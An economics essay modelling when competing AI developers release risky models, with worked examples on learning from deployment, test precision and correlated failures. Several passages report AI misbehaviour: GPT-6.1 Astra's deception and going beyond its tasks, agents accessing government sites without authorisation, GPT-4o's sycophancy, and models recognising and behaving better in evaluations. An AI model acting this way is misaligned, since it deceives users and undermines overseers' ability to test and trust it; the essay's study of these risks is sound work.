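# Does shared evidence from deployment make competing AI developers too cautious or too reckless?

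## The question and a simple model of it

Companies that develop advanced AI models compete to sell similar products, and each has to decide when a new model is safe enough to release, meaning make available to users outside the company. Developers test their models first, but tests leave some doubt, and part of that doubt goes away only once many people use the model. When one company releases a model, its rivals can watch what happens and learn something about their own models without releasing them. If the release goes badly, it may harm those rivals too, along with users and people who never chose to use the model.

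Economic theory gives reasons to expect that competing AI developers could be either too cautious or too reckless. A company may hold back so that it can learn from a rival's release, in which case too few risky models come out. It may also release too early because it fears losing customers to a faster rival, in which case too many do. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives both mistakes from a single economic model of two firms. Which one occurs depends on how risky the technology is, how much a firm gains by being first, how similar the two firms' AI models are, and how well tests work. Predicting the mistake therefore requires estimating the size of each effect.

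### Why a release is an experiment

Economists use "experiment" to mean trying something of unknown quality and learning from the results how good it is. At least one large developer describes its releases in roughly these terms. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a principle of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases gradually more capable models and uses what it learns from real-world use to make the next ones safer. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the post biases the company towards releasing a model unless it has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection is about the burden of proof and does not dispute that releases produce evidence.

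Tests cannot fully replace evidence from deployment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. It also reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

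When a company runs an experiment, its rivals can learn from it too. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives an example from aviation. After investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus dropped its plan to use the same type of battery in its A350 and went back to the older nickel–cadmium type. Evidence that a developer gets from a rival's release, without running the experiment itself, is called an information spillover.

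Economists study such situations as games of strategic experimentation, in which each player's risky trial produces evidence that all players can use. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) builds on the "two-armed bandit", a standard problem in which a single player chooses repeatedly between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option whose quality can be learned only by trying it. Bolton and Harris gave this problem to many players at once and let them watch each other. Evidence then becomes a public good, and each player has a reason to free-ride by waiting for a rival to run the risky trial and then using the result. Bolton and Harris also found that a player may experiment more today to bring forward the trials that others will run later, which works against free-riding.

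Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, model players such as health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug, or oil companies deciding how much to drill at an unexplored site. In their model, the players experiment too little because they free-ride. That result depends on all players seeing one another's results. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) studies the case where players see one another's choices but not the outcomes. As long as no conclusive news arrives, the amount of experimentation in the pure-strategy equilibria is then between one and two times the socially optimal amount.

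### Four effects on others, and two benchmarks

A developer deciding whether to release a model, if it cares only about its own profit, weighs what it will earn if the model is safe against what it will lose if it is not. The release also has four effects on other people.

Two of these effects are good for others. Rivals get free evidence about their own models, and users usually gain more from a safe model than they pay for it. The developer collects neither benefit, so it releases too rarely, passing up some releases that would have been worth making. The other two effects are bad for others. A release can take business from rivals, in which case part of the developer's profit is a rival's loss. A failure can also cause users, bystanders and other developers more harm than the developer bears. A developer that ignores these losses will release too often, and some of its releases will do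 more harm than good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related distinction about the speed of AI development, between the part of racing that comes from a hazard falling on others and the part that comes from the contest itself.

Whether releases are too rare or too frequent depends on the benchmark, and there are two natural ones. The joint-profit benchmark is the set of release decisions that would maximise the developers' combined profits. The social benchmark is the set that would maximise benefits minus harms for everyone, including users and bystanders. Developers are too cautious relative to a benchmark if they withhold releases it includes or make them later than it specifies, and too reckless if they make releases it excludes or make them earlier than it specifies.

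| Effect of a release on others | Error if the developer ignores it | Part of joint profit? | Part of social welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free evidence for rivals | Too cautious | Yes | Yes |
| User benefits the developer does not capture | Too cautious | No | Yes |
| Business that rivals lose | Too reckless | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to others | Too reckless | Only harm to other developers | Yes |

*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) compares its players with a planner who maximises their average payoff, and Keller and colleagues use much the same benchmark. These games include only the players, so joint profit and social welfare are the same thing. A theorem that players experiment too little therefore means that they experiment less than would serve their own joint interests. It extends to the public only if the benefits and harms outside the industry leave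 the answer unchanged, and there is no particular reason to assume that they do with AI.

### A lone developer

An invented example makes these effects easier to measure. It simplifies the single-firm model that Choi and colleagues start with, and its numbers are not estimates for any real company.

There are two periods. Each developer serves its own separate market, so nobody loses customers to a rival, and the developers' models are either all safe or all unsafe. The prior risk, λ, is the probability, before any evidence, that they are unsafe. A safe model earns its developer 1 in each period it is on the market. An unsafe model fails in the period of its release and earns nothing. Its developer bears a one-time own loss of L = 100 and then withdraws it. The weight of the future, δ, is 1, so second-period payoffs count as much as first-period ones. There is no testing before release. Choi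 and colleagues show that the option of delaying for a test makes no difference to a lone developer's decision if the test catches less than a share δ/(1 + δ) of unsafe models, which is half of them when δ is 1.

Suppose first that the world lasts for only one period. The developer earns 1 with probability 1 − λ and loses L with probability λ, so release pays if

(1 − λ) − λL > 0, or λ < 1/(1 + L).

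With L = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99%. The developer should release a model with a 0.5% chance of being unsafe and shelve one with a 1.5% chance.

Now add the second period. A safe model earns 1 twice. An unsafe one still costs 100 only once, because the developer has seen it fail and taken it off the market. Release pays if

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL > 0, or λ < (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L).

The threshold is now 2/102, or 1.96%. Over one period, the model with the 1.5% risk brings an expected gain of 0.985 against an expected loss of 1.5. Over two periods, the expected gain is 1.97 against the same expected loss, so the developer comes out 0.47 ahead on average. It accepts a losing bet in the first period to learn whether deploying in the second is worthwhile.

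The gap between 0.99% and 1.96% is the value of learning something and being able to act on it. If the developer could not withdraw an unsafe model and incurred the loss of 100 again in the second period, it would face the same odds twice, and its threshold would stay at 0.99%. The gap widens as the future becomes more important. With δ = 4, where the second period counts as much as four ordinary ones, the threshold rises to 5/105, or 4.76%.

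Is this developer too cautious or too reckless? By the joint-profit benchmark it cannot be either, since it has no rivals and joint profit is just its own profit. (With a second developer waiting to see what happens, the evidence would be worth something to that company too, and the joint-profit threshold would be higher than 1.96%.) The social benchmark can go either way. Let S be the total benefit per period of a safe model to everyone, in units of the developer's own profit, and let D be the total harm from a failure, including the developer's own loss. The social threshold has the same form as the private one:

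λ < (1 + δ)S/[(1 + δ)S + D].

If S is 4, everyone together gains four times what the developer earns. If a failure does total harm of 200, the social threshold is 8/208, or 3.85%, and a developer that stops at 1.96% is too cautious. If the harm is 1,000, the social threshold is 8/1,008, or 0.79%, and the same developer, still stopping at 1.96%, is too reckless. The private and social thresholds agree only when D/L equals S, which here means a harm of 400. Choi and colleagues show more generally that a developer has the right incentives when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. So even without competition, knowing that a company releases risky models is not enough to tell whether it releases too many.

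### Learning from a period without failure

In the example a single quiet period settles everything, because an unsafe model always fails at once. Real failures may take longer to appear. Let h be the probability that an unsafe model fails in any one period, and suppose that a safe model never fails. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the remaining risk after one period without failure:

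λ′ = λ(1 − h)/(1 − λh).

The numerator is the probability that the model is unsafe and doesn't fail during the period, and the denominator is the probability that no failure occurs, whether or not the model is safe. If the prior risk is 1.5% and h is one half, then out of 10,000 cases, 150 involve an unsafe model, and 75 of those models fail during the period. That leaves 75 unsafe models among the 9,925 cases without a failure, so the risk falls to about 0.76%. A second period without a failure lowers it to about 0.38%, while a failure at any point raises it to 100%.

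In this pattern, called bad-news learning, failures are the informative events, and a stretch without them slowly raises confidence. At the oil companies' new site, by contrast, a discovery is the informative event, and the drillers grow more pessimistic the longer they find nothing. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) classes new drugs, medical devices and hydraulic fracturing as bad-news cases. AI models with rare but severe failures seem to fit there as well. The paper also points out that players who expect to grow more confident as time passes without a failure are tempted to delay their own trials and learn from other players' trials instead.

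Slower learning is worth less to the developer. Suppose that h is one half and that an unsafe model earns 1 in any period in which it does not fail. The lone developer's threshold is then 1.98% in the one-period world and 2.62% in the two-period world. Both thresholds are higher than before because an unsafe model may now avoid failing. But the chance to learn raises the threshold by only about a third, compared with almost doubling it before.

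Developers learn faster when there are more of them. In the model of Keller and Rady, confidence grows in proportion to the total amount of experimenting that all players do. If three developers release similar models in the same period and none fails, a prior risk of 1.5% drops to about 0.19%, rather than the 0.76% it would reach with one developer. This assumes that the three models are either all safe or all unsafe, that if they are unsafe each fails independently of the others, and that everyone would notice any failure.

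## What a release reveals, and how far it applies to rival models

The example of three developers assumed that their models were all safe or all unsafe and that everyone would notice any failure. It also left out the testing that developers do before release. In reality, developers' models differ, some faults take a long time to appear, and companies do not publish everything they find. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of how much a release reveals under these conditions and how much of that a rival can use.

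### What tests catch and what they miss

Test precision, β, is the probability that testing before release detects an unsafe model. If the test never fails a safe model, a pass lowers the estimated risk by the same formula as a period without failure, with β in place of h. A prior risk of 1.5% drops to 0.15% if β is 0.9, but only to 0.76% if β is 0.5. A developer that assumes β is 0.9 when it is actually 0.5 therefore underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of five.

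In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, its successor, in October. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that it was also more prone to deception than OpenAI's earlier models.

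The fault came with an improvement. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI already knew of such faults. It had recently disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and had then paused training of its most advanced models.

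In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to stop a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not cover sycophancy. The company relied on the positive results and released the update.

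The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, two days of general use had shown OpenAI that the model was misbehaving, which weeks of preparation had not revealed. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the fault, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

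Nobody can calculate β from these two cases. When a developer withholds a model, the public never finds out whether it would have caused harm, and when a test misses a fault, the miss is counted only if the fault later becomes visible. The cases do suggest that β varies with the type of fault. OpenAI's tests detected deception in 2026, when the company was looking for it. Its 2025 tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and were unlikely to detect flattery. Even then, the testers' unease was a warning of sorts, so part of the error lay in the decision to release the model.

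OpenAI expects to learn some things only after release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, treats the abilities elicited in testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. It also says that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, than evaluating the model beforehand.

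A more awkward problem is that a model may behave better in a test than in real use. As Bengio and colleagues warned, models can increasingly tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which nine frontier models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

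*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Such counts are a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can do so without mentioning it.

Recognising a test reduces β only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on how often that happens is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites findings that models which voice awareness of a test often behave more safely, and that adding or removing such reasoning changes how often they act covertly. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some cases when Anthropic's researchers steered it away from voicing awareness. But *A Calibrated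 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

This problem casts more doubt on a pass than on a fail, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass when it should not. It is much harder to see how recognising a test could explain GPT-6.1 Astra's bad results.

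### How the evidence reaches rivals

Rivals learn most directly from the released model, which their own staff can use and test. Academics and other outsiders do the same and publish what they find. But none of them can see the developer's usage records, where a fault that affects one user in a million would show up.

Developers also publish system cards, documents that describe a model and its safety testing. The 9% figure above comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 and is useful to any company that relies on similar tests. The developer decides what to include, and smaller updates may get much less documentation. OpenAI admitted that it didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes said too little.

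Its later account of the incident was far more useful to competitors. One week after the rollout finished, any company that trained on user ratings could read that such ratings might have contributed to sycophancy, and that a small trial had not revealed the problem even though its users were satisfied. Companies appear to use such material. In a submission under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer (apparently OpenAI) answered yes when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those shared by other organisations, to identify risks.

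In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI lists the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it uses in assessing risk. Members can keep this information private, so developers outside the Forum may learn nothing from it.

Two laws also require developers to share evidence, mainly with governments. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts those reports from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office is to publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of incidents each year. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose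 models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act's code of practice also requires technical documentation for EU officials to review, according to CIO Dive.

| Source | What rivals can learn | What usually stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| The released model, and outside research on it | How it behaves in tests that outsiders can run | Usage records, training data, details of safeguards |
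| System cards | Test results that the developer chooses to publish | Most transcripts, and results for abandoned versions |
| Published accounts of incidents | The suspected cause and the missed warnings | User data and the exact training set-up |
| Frontier Model Forum | What other members choose to share | The exchanges themselves, for anyone outside the Forum |
| California's SB 53 | Risk-management frameworks and, from 2027, yearly incident summaries | Individual incident reports |
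| EU AI Act and code of practice | Public summaries of safety frameworks | Incident reports and documentation sent to officials |

Rivals therefore learn most about faults that ordinary users can see, and least about near misses that a company finds in its own records. The severe incidents that the two laws cover might interest a competitor more than anything in a system card, but the competitor may have to wait a year to learn of one, and then only from an anonymous line in a summary.

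### How alike rival models are

Even perfect information about one model helps another developer only if the two models tend to be safe or unsafe together. The correlation ρ measures the strength of this tendency. If both models have the same prior risk λ of being unsafe, learning that the first is safe lowers the second's risk to λ(1 − ρ), while learning that the first is unsafe raises it to λ + ρ(1 − λ).

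With λ at 1.5% and ρ at 0.5, good news about the first model lowers the risk of the second to 0.75%, and bad news raises it to about 51%. With ρ at only 0.1, good news lowers the risk only slightly, to 1.35%, but bad news still raises it to about 11%, more than seven times the prior. So a developer should pay attention when a rival's model fails, even if the two models have little in common, but should take comfort from a rival's success only if the models are very similar.

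There seems to be no direct measurement of ρ for severe failures, which are too rare to count, but researchers have measured how often models make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

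Other measures give higher or lower numbers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. It counted every case in which at least one model of a pair was wrong, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both got wrong. After a correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Buying from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent failures, but the overlap is far from total.

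Wrong answers to exam questions are a poor stand-in for dangerous behaviour. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested such behaviour more directly in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They gave 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious, to seven small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts. Only one model did so for 159 of those, and all seven did for 18, or 3.5%.

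The models' failures overlapped more than the 3.5% suggests. The seven models produced 1,535 harmful responses, about three for each of the 509 prompts. If each model had failed independently at its own rate, the failures would have been spread over about 1,370 prompts, or about 1,250 if only malicious prompts could cause them, and all seven models would have been extremely unlikely to fail on even one of the same prompts. Models from the same family shared even more failures. On 43 prompts, all three models in Google's Gemma family failed and no other model did. Mishra and colleagues attribute such overlap to shared training data and methods.

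Larger models can behave very differently in ordinary conditions but fail in the same way under stress. *History Anchors* (2026) tested models on 100 scenarios in which an agent had already taken several harmful steps and had to choose the next one. Two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models never chose an unsafe action, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one 76% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48%. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, the first four models chose unsafe actions between 91% and 98% of the time. A record of safe behavior from any of these four would not have revealed their shared weakness. Yet Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, became only 14 percentage points less safe, so even models from the same company reacted differently.

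Models can differ more under stress. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), most leading models had few or no violations in ordinary use, while one DeepSeek model had a violation rate of 11.67%. Deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards widened these differences. How models compare also depends on the type of risk. *DeepSight* (2026) scored 14 models on nine types of severe risk, and no model came first on more than two.

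Developers choose different training signals, and a rival that gave user ratings no weight would have had less to fear from the fault in GPT-4o. They also put different safeguards around their models, so the same weakness may cause harm in one product and not in another. Their users differ too. A company that mostly sells programming tools would learn little from its customers about emotional reliance on chatbots, so its lack of incidents would be of little use to a company that runs a popular chatbot. A single value of ρ is therefore hard to defend. A high value seems reasonable for weaknesses that come from methods everyone uses, and a low one for faults that come from a single company's choices.

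### Why a quiet record can mislead

A period without failure is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, independently of other uses. The probability of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5%:

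(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. The four models that never chose an unsafe action in 100 scenarios could still have a true failure rate of about 3% in scenarios of that kind. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million uses without a failure.

A full release can reach far more people than a trial. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If nobody came to serious harm in a trial with 10,000 users, the rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which would mean 150,000 people among 500 million.

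The same arithmetic limits what a rival learns. If an unsafe model fails once in a million uses, it has a 90% chance of getting through 100,000 uses without failing. That record would lower a 1.5% prior probability that the model is unsafe only to 1.36%. Three million uses without a failure would lower it to about 0.08%. These figures count only uses that could have exposed the fault, so if a failure requires a skilled attacker, a hundred million requests for recipes and holiday plans don't count.

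Evidence from deployment also goes out of date. GPT-4o kept its name through five major updates in its first year, and the April 2025 update introduced a new fault. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then two related models, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for the following month. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. If a company's experience with one model may not apply to its own next model, a rival should be even more careful about relying on it.

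A harmful process may also have begun without anyone noticing. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a planner who pushes some quantity, such as the temperature or the number of infections, to levels not tried before. Crossing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that occurs only after a random delay, and the planner cannot see whether it has been triggered. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes before the ice gives way.

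They call the probability that past experiments have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet occurred, the "legacy of the past". Their formula is simple for a single release. Let λ be the probability that the release triggers a catastrophe, and let m be the average delay. After time t without a catastrophe, the legacy is

λe^(−t/m)/(1 − λ + λe^(−t/m)).

If λ is 1.5% and the average delay is two years, the legacy is still 1.33% after three months, 0.92% after a year, and 0.12% after about five years. A rival that waits three months for the results of someone else's release therefore learns very little about this kind of harm.

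Further releases can raise the legacy even while everything remains quiet. Suppose a developer releases a more capable model every three months, and each has a 1.5% chance of triggering a catastrophe if none is already under way. Right after the fourth release, nine months after the first, the probability that a catastrophe is under way is about 4.9%, even though no harm has appeared. Four releases without an accident are weak evidence of safety here, because with a two-year delay most of the harm they might have caused would not yet have had time to appear. The legacy would be lower if the developer had spread the same four releases over a longer period, because the older ones would have had more time to reveal any harm.

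Liski and Salanié find that a higher legacy can call for more or less caution, depending on whether the planner can still reduce the damage. If retreating to a lower level would make the catastrophe much less severe, a high legacy is a reason to retreat at first and resume experimenting later if nothing happens. If retreating would help little, a high legacy makes the planner less cautious, since the harm is probably coming anyway and the planner can enjoy the benefits in the meantime.

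Their applications are pandemics and climate change, and it is not obvious which fits AI better. Developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, and this may limit harm that is still developing. Once they have published a model's files, they cannot recall the copies.

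## How fast a single decision-maker would release

One way to judge whether competing developers release too much or too little is to compare them with a single decision-maker who has no rivals, counts every benefit and harm, and can learn along the way. Economists call this hypothetical decision-maker a social planner, and the planner's choices are the social benchmark. Even a planner would release some risky models. Economists disagree about whether the chance to learn should make the planner release them sooner or later, mainly because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from and whether the planner can undo a release.

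### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors that all start with an old technology. A planner can switch any sector to a new technology, such as generative AI, whose quality grows faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning that it has very harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, and every sector using the new technology then suffers damage each year. The planner then wants to switch all of them back, but some cannot switch. In their example, schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

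Let λ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has occurred yet, and let h be the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. As in other bad-news cases, λ falls as long as nothing happens:

dλ/dt = −hλ(1 − λ).

Write Q_O and Q_N for a sector's output under the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N for their growth rates, and ρ for the discount rate, which must exceed g_N. When a disaster strikes, a sector that has adopted the new technology is stuck with it with probability η. Its yearly damage is then d times its output, where d is at least 1. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the planner should switch a sector before any disaster if

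Q_N − Q_O > λhη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, λh is the chance per year of a disaster, and the bracket is the cost of being stuck. That cost has two parts: the old technology's output, which the sector loses for good, and the damage in excess of what the new technology produces. Solving for d gives the highest damage that the planner will risk in any sector:

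d* = 1 + (ρ − g_N)[(1 − Q_O/Q_N)/(λhη) − (Q_O/Q_N)/(ρ − g_O)].

As time passes without a disaster, λ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Both changes raise d*, so the planner starts with the least dangerous sectors and gradually adds more dangerous ones. Switching every sector at once would increase output today, but a disaster would then leave many of them unable to switch back.

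Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector is stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and the two technologies start out equally good. With these numbers, their formula gives the following path as long as no disaster occurs:

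| Year | Remaining risk of disaster | Sectors switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors switched if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is convex for most of the way, starting slowly and then speeding up, because the planner's tolerance for damage depends on 1/λ. When the risk halves from 4% to 2%, the planner can accept roughly twice the damage, so later falls in risk open up many more sectors than earlier ones. This convex pattern is less robust than the advice to go gradually. An appendix to Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper shows that learning can push towards the opposite pattern, fast at first and then slowing, if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology but not in how much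 harm it does there.

Surprisingly, the faster-growing technology in the table takes almost 60 years to reach full adoption, while the slower-growing one takes a little over 40. Its adoption is slightly ahead at first but far behind after year 30. In this model damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse every year. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about 71 if growth is 2.6%, but 500 if it is 3.8%. Faster growth also increases the benefits, but most of them lie far in the future, and a planner who waits a few years still gets those.

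This result depends on the assumptions about damage. In the working paper, faster growth calls for faster adoption if damage is a fixed amount, and the same is true in the published article for sectors where damage is smaller than output. Some harms from AI probably grow with capability (a better language model writes better disinformation), but it is harder to say whether they grow faster than the benefits in any given sector.

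Private firms that count only part of the damage switch too early. In one illustration, a firm counts only the square root of the damage d, or 2 instead of 4, and full adoption takes about 30 or 40 years, depending on the growth rate. Firms may also switch in the wrong order, since disinformation that is disastrous for democracy can be profitable for a social media platform. In the model, evidence arrives at the same rate whatever firms do, so they never have a reason to let others go first. The model therefore leaves out the free-riding that could make them too cautious.

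### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can learn without releasing anything, because the timing of the disaster is the same even if no sector has adopted the technology. They make this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology becomes widespread. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls learning without release "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through use.

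Gans's model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses x, the share of possible uses to allow, from 0 to 1. Each unit of use brings a benefit b per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, the planner learns this in the first period with probability x. If no harm appears, the planner lowers λ using the usual formula for a period without failure, with x in place of h.

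If the planner can reverse adoption, the best choice is to allow everything at once when

λ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb),

and otherwise to allow nothing. Suppose that b is 1, d is 101 and δ is 1, so that a harmful technology causes a net loss of 100. The thresholds are then the same as for the lone developer in the opening example, 1.96% with the chance to learn and 0.99% without it, and for the same reason: an expected loss in the first period can be worth accepting for what it reveals.

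Now suppose that the planner cannot reverse adoption but can still refuse to extend it. If the planner intends to allow everything in the second period unless harm appears, the expected payoff is

(x + δ)(b − λd) + δλ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first term is what the planner would get without learning anything. The second is the value of learning. It is zero when x is 0, because nobody finds out anything, and also when x is 1, because there is nothing left to hold back. With the same numbers as before, the planner should allow everything at once if the risk is below 0.50%, 62% of uses if it is 0.8%, and 45% if it is 1.1%. Above about 1.19%, the planner should allow nothing. (These figures follow from the payoffs that Gans states. Some of the thresholds printed in the 2024 manuscript do not.)

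Learning therefore makes an optimistic planner slower and a mildly pessimistic one faster. Without it, the planner would have allowed everything at 0.8% and nothing at 1.1%. Gans sorts the cases by comparing each planner with one who will never learn anything:

| How the planner learns | The planner can reverse adoption | The planner cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Release sooner | Optimists release less at first; pessimists may release more |
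| By waiting | No change in the first period | Optimists release less at first; pessimists do not change |

Both kinds of learning exist in practice. Gans points out that laboratory tests can find a technology's direct effects but not how people change their behaviour once it is widely used. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless until millions use it. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users fits this description, but the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra does not, because OpenAI found it in testing. When tests can find a fault, release adds risk but gives the planner little extra information.

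### Small trials and disagreement about risk

Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in development. His own model gives them little support when adoption is reversible, because a trial with 1% of users has only a 1% chance of revealing harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that earlier users reveal more than later ones. If κ is the number of users needed to learn about the harm for certain, a trial with n users is informative with probability (n/κ)^a, where a is less than 1. When a is one half and κ is the whole population, a trial with 1% of users has a 10% chance of being informative.

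The planner in this model releases immediately if the expected benefit per user covers the expected harm. If it does not, the planner runs a trial of size

n = κ(aΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − a)),

up to a maximum of κ. N is the population, and Λ compares what the planner can gain from information with what it costs. It equals δ times the expected gain per person from a later release that goes ahead only if the results are good, divided by the expected net loss from each trial user.

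Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and each use yields a gain of 1 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not. Gans's planner would shelve it. In a simplified version of the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, where an informative trial reveals whether the AI model is safe, each trial user brings an expected net loss of 4.05. Good results are worth 0.95 per person, so Λ is about 0.23 if δ is 1. With the same a and κ as above, the planner should test the AI model on about 1.4% of the population. The trial has a 12% chance of being informative, and if it isn't, the planner withdraws the AI model.

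An unregulated developer may also run a trial, but it counts only the harm it suffers itself, and it may think the risk is smaller than the regulator does. Economists' standard remedy for uncounted harm is a tax equal to that harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that taxing actual damage after it occurs works if everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose the damage would be 100 per user, and the regulator believes the risk is 5% while the developer believes it is 0.5%. The regulator then expects damage of 5 per user, but the developer expects to pay only 0.5 and goes ahead. The tax also fails if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

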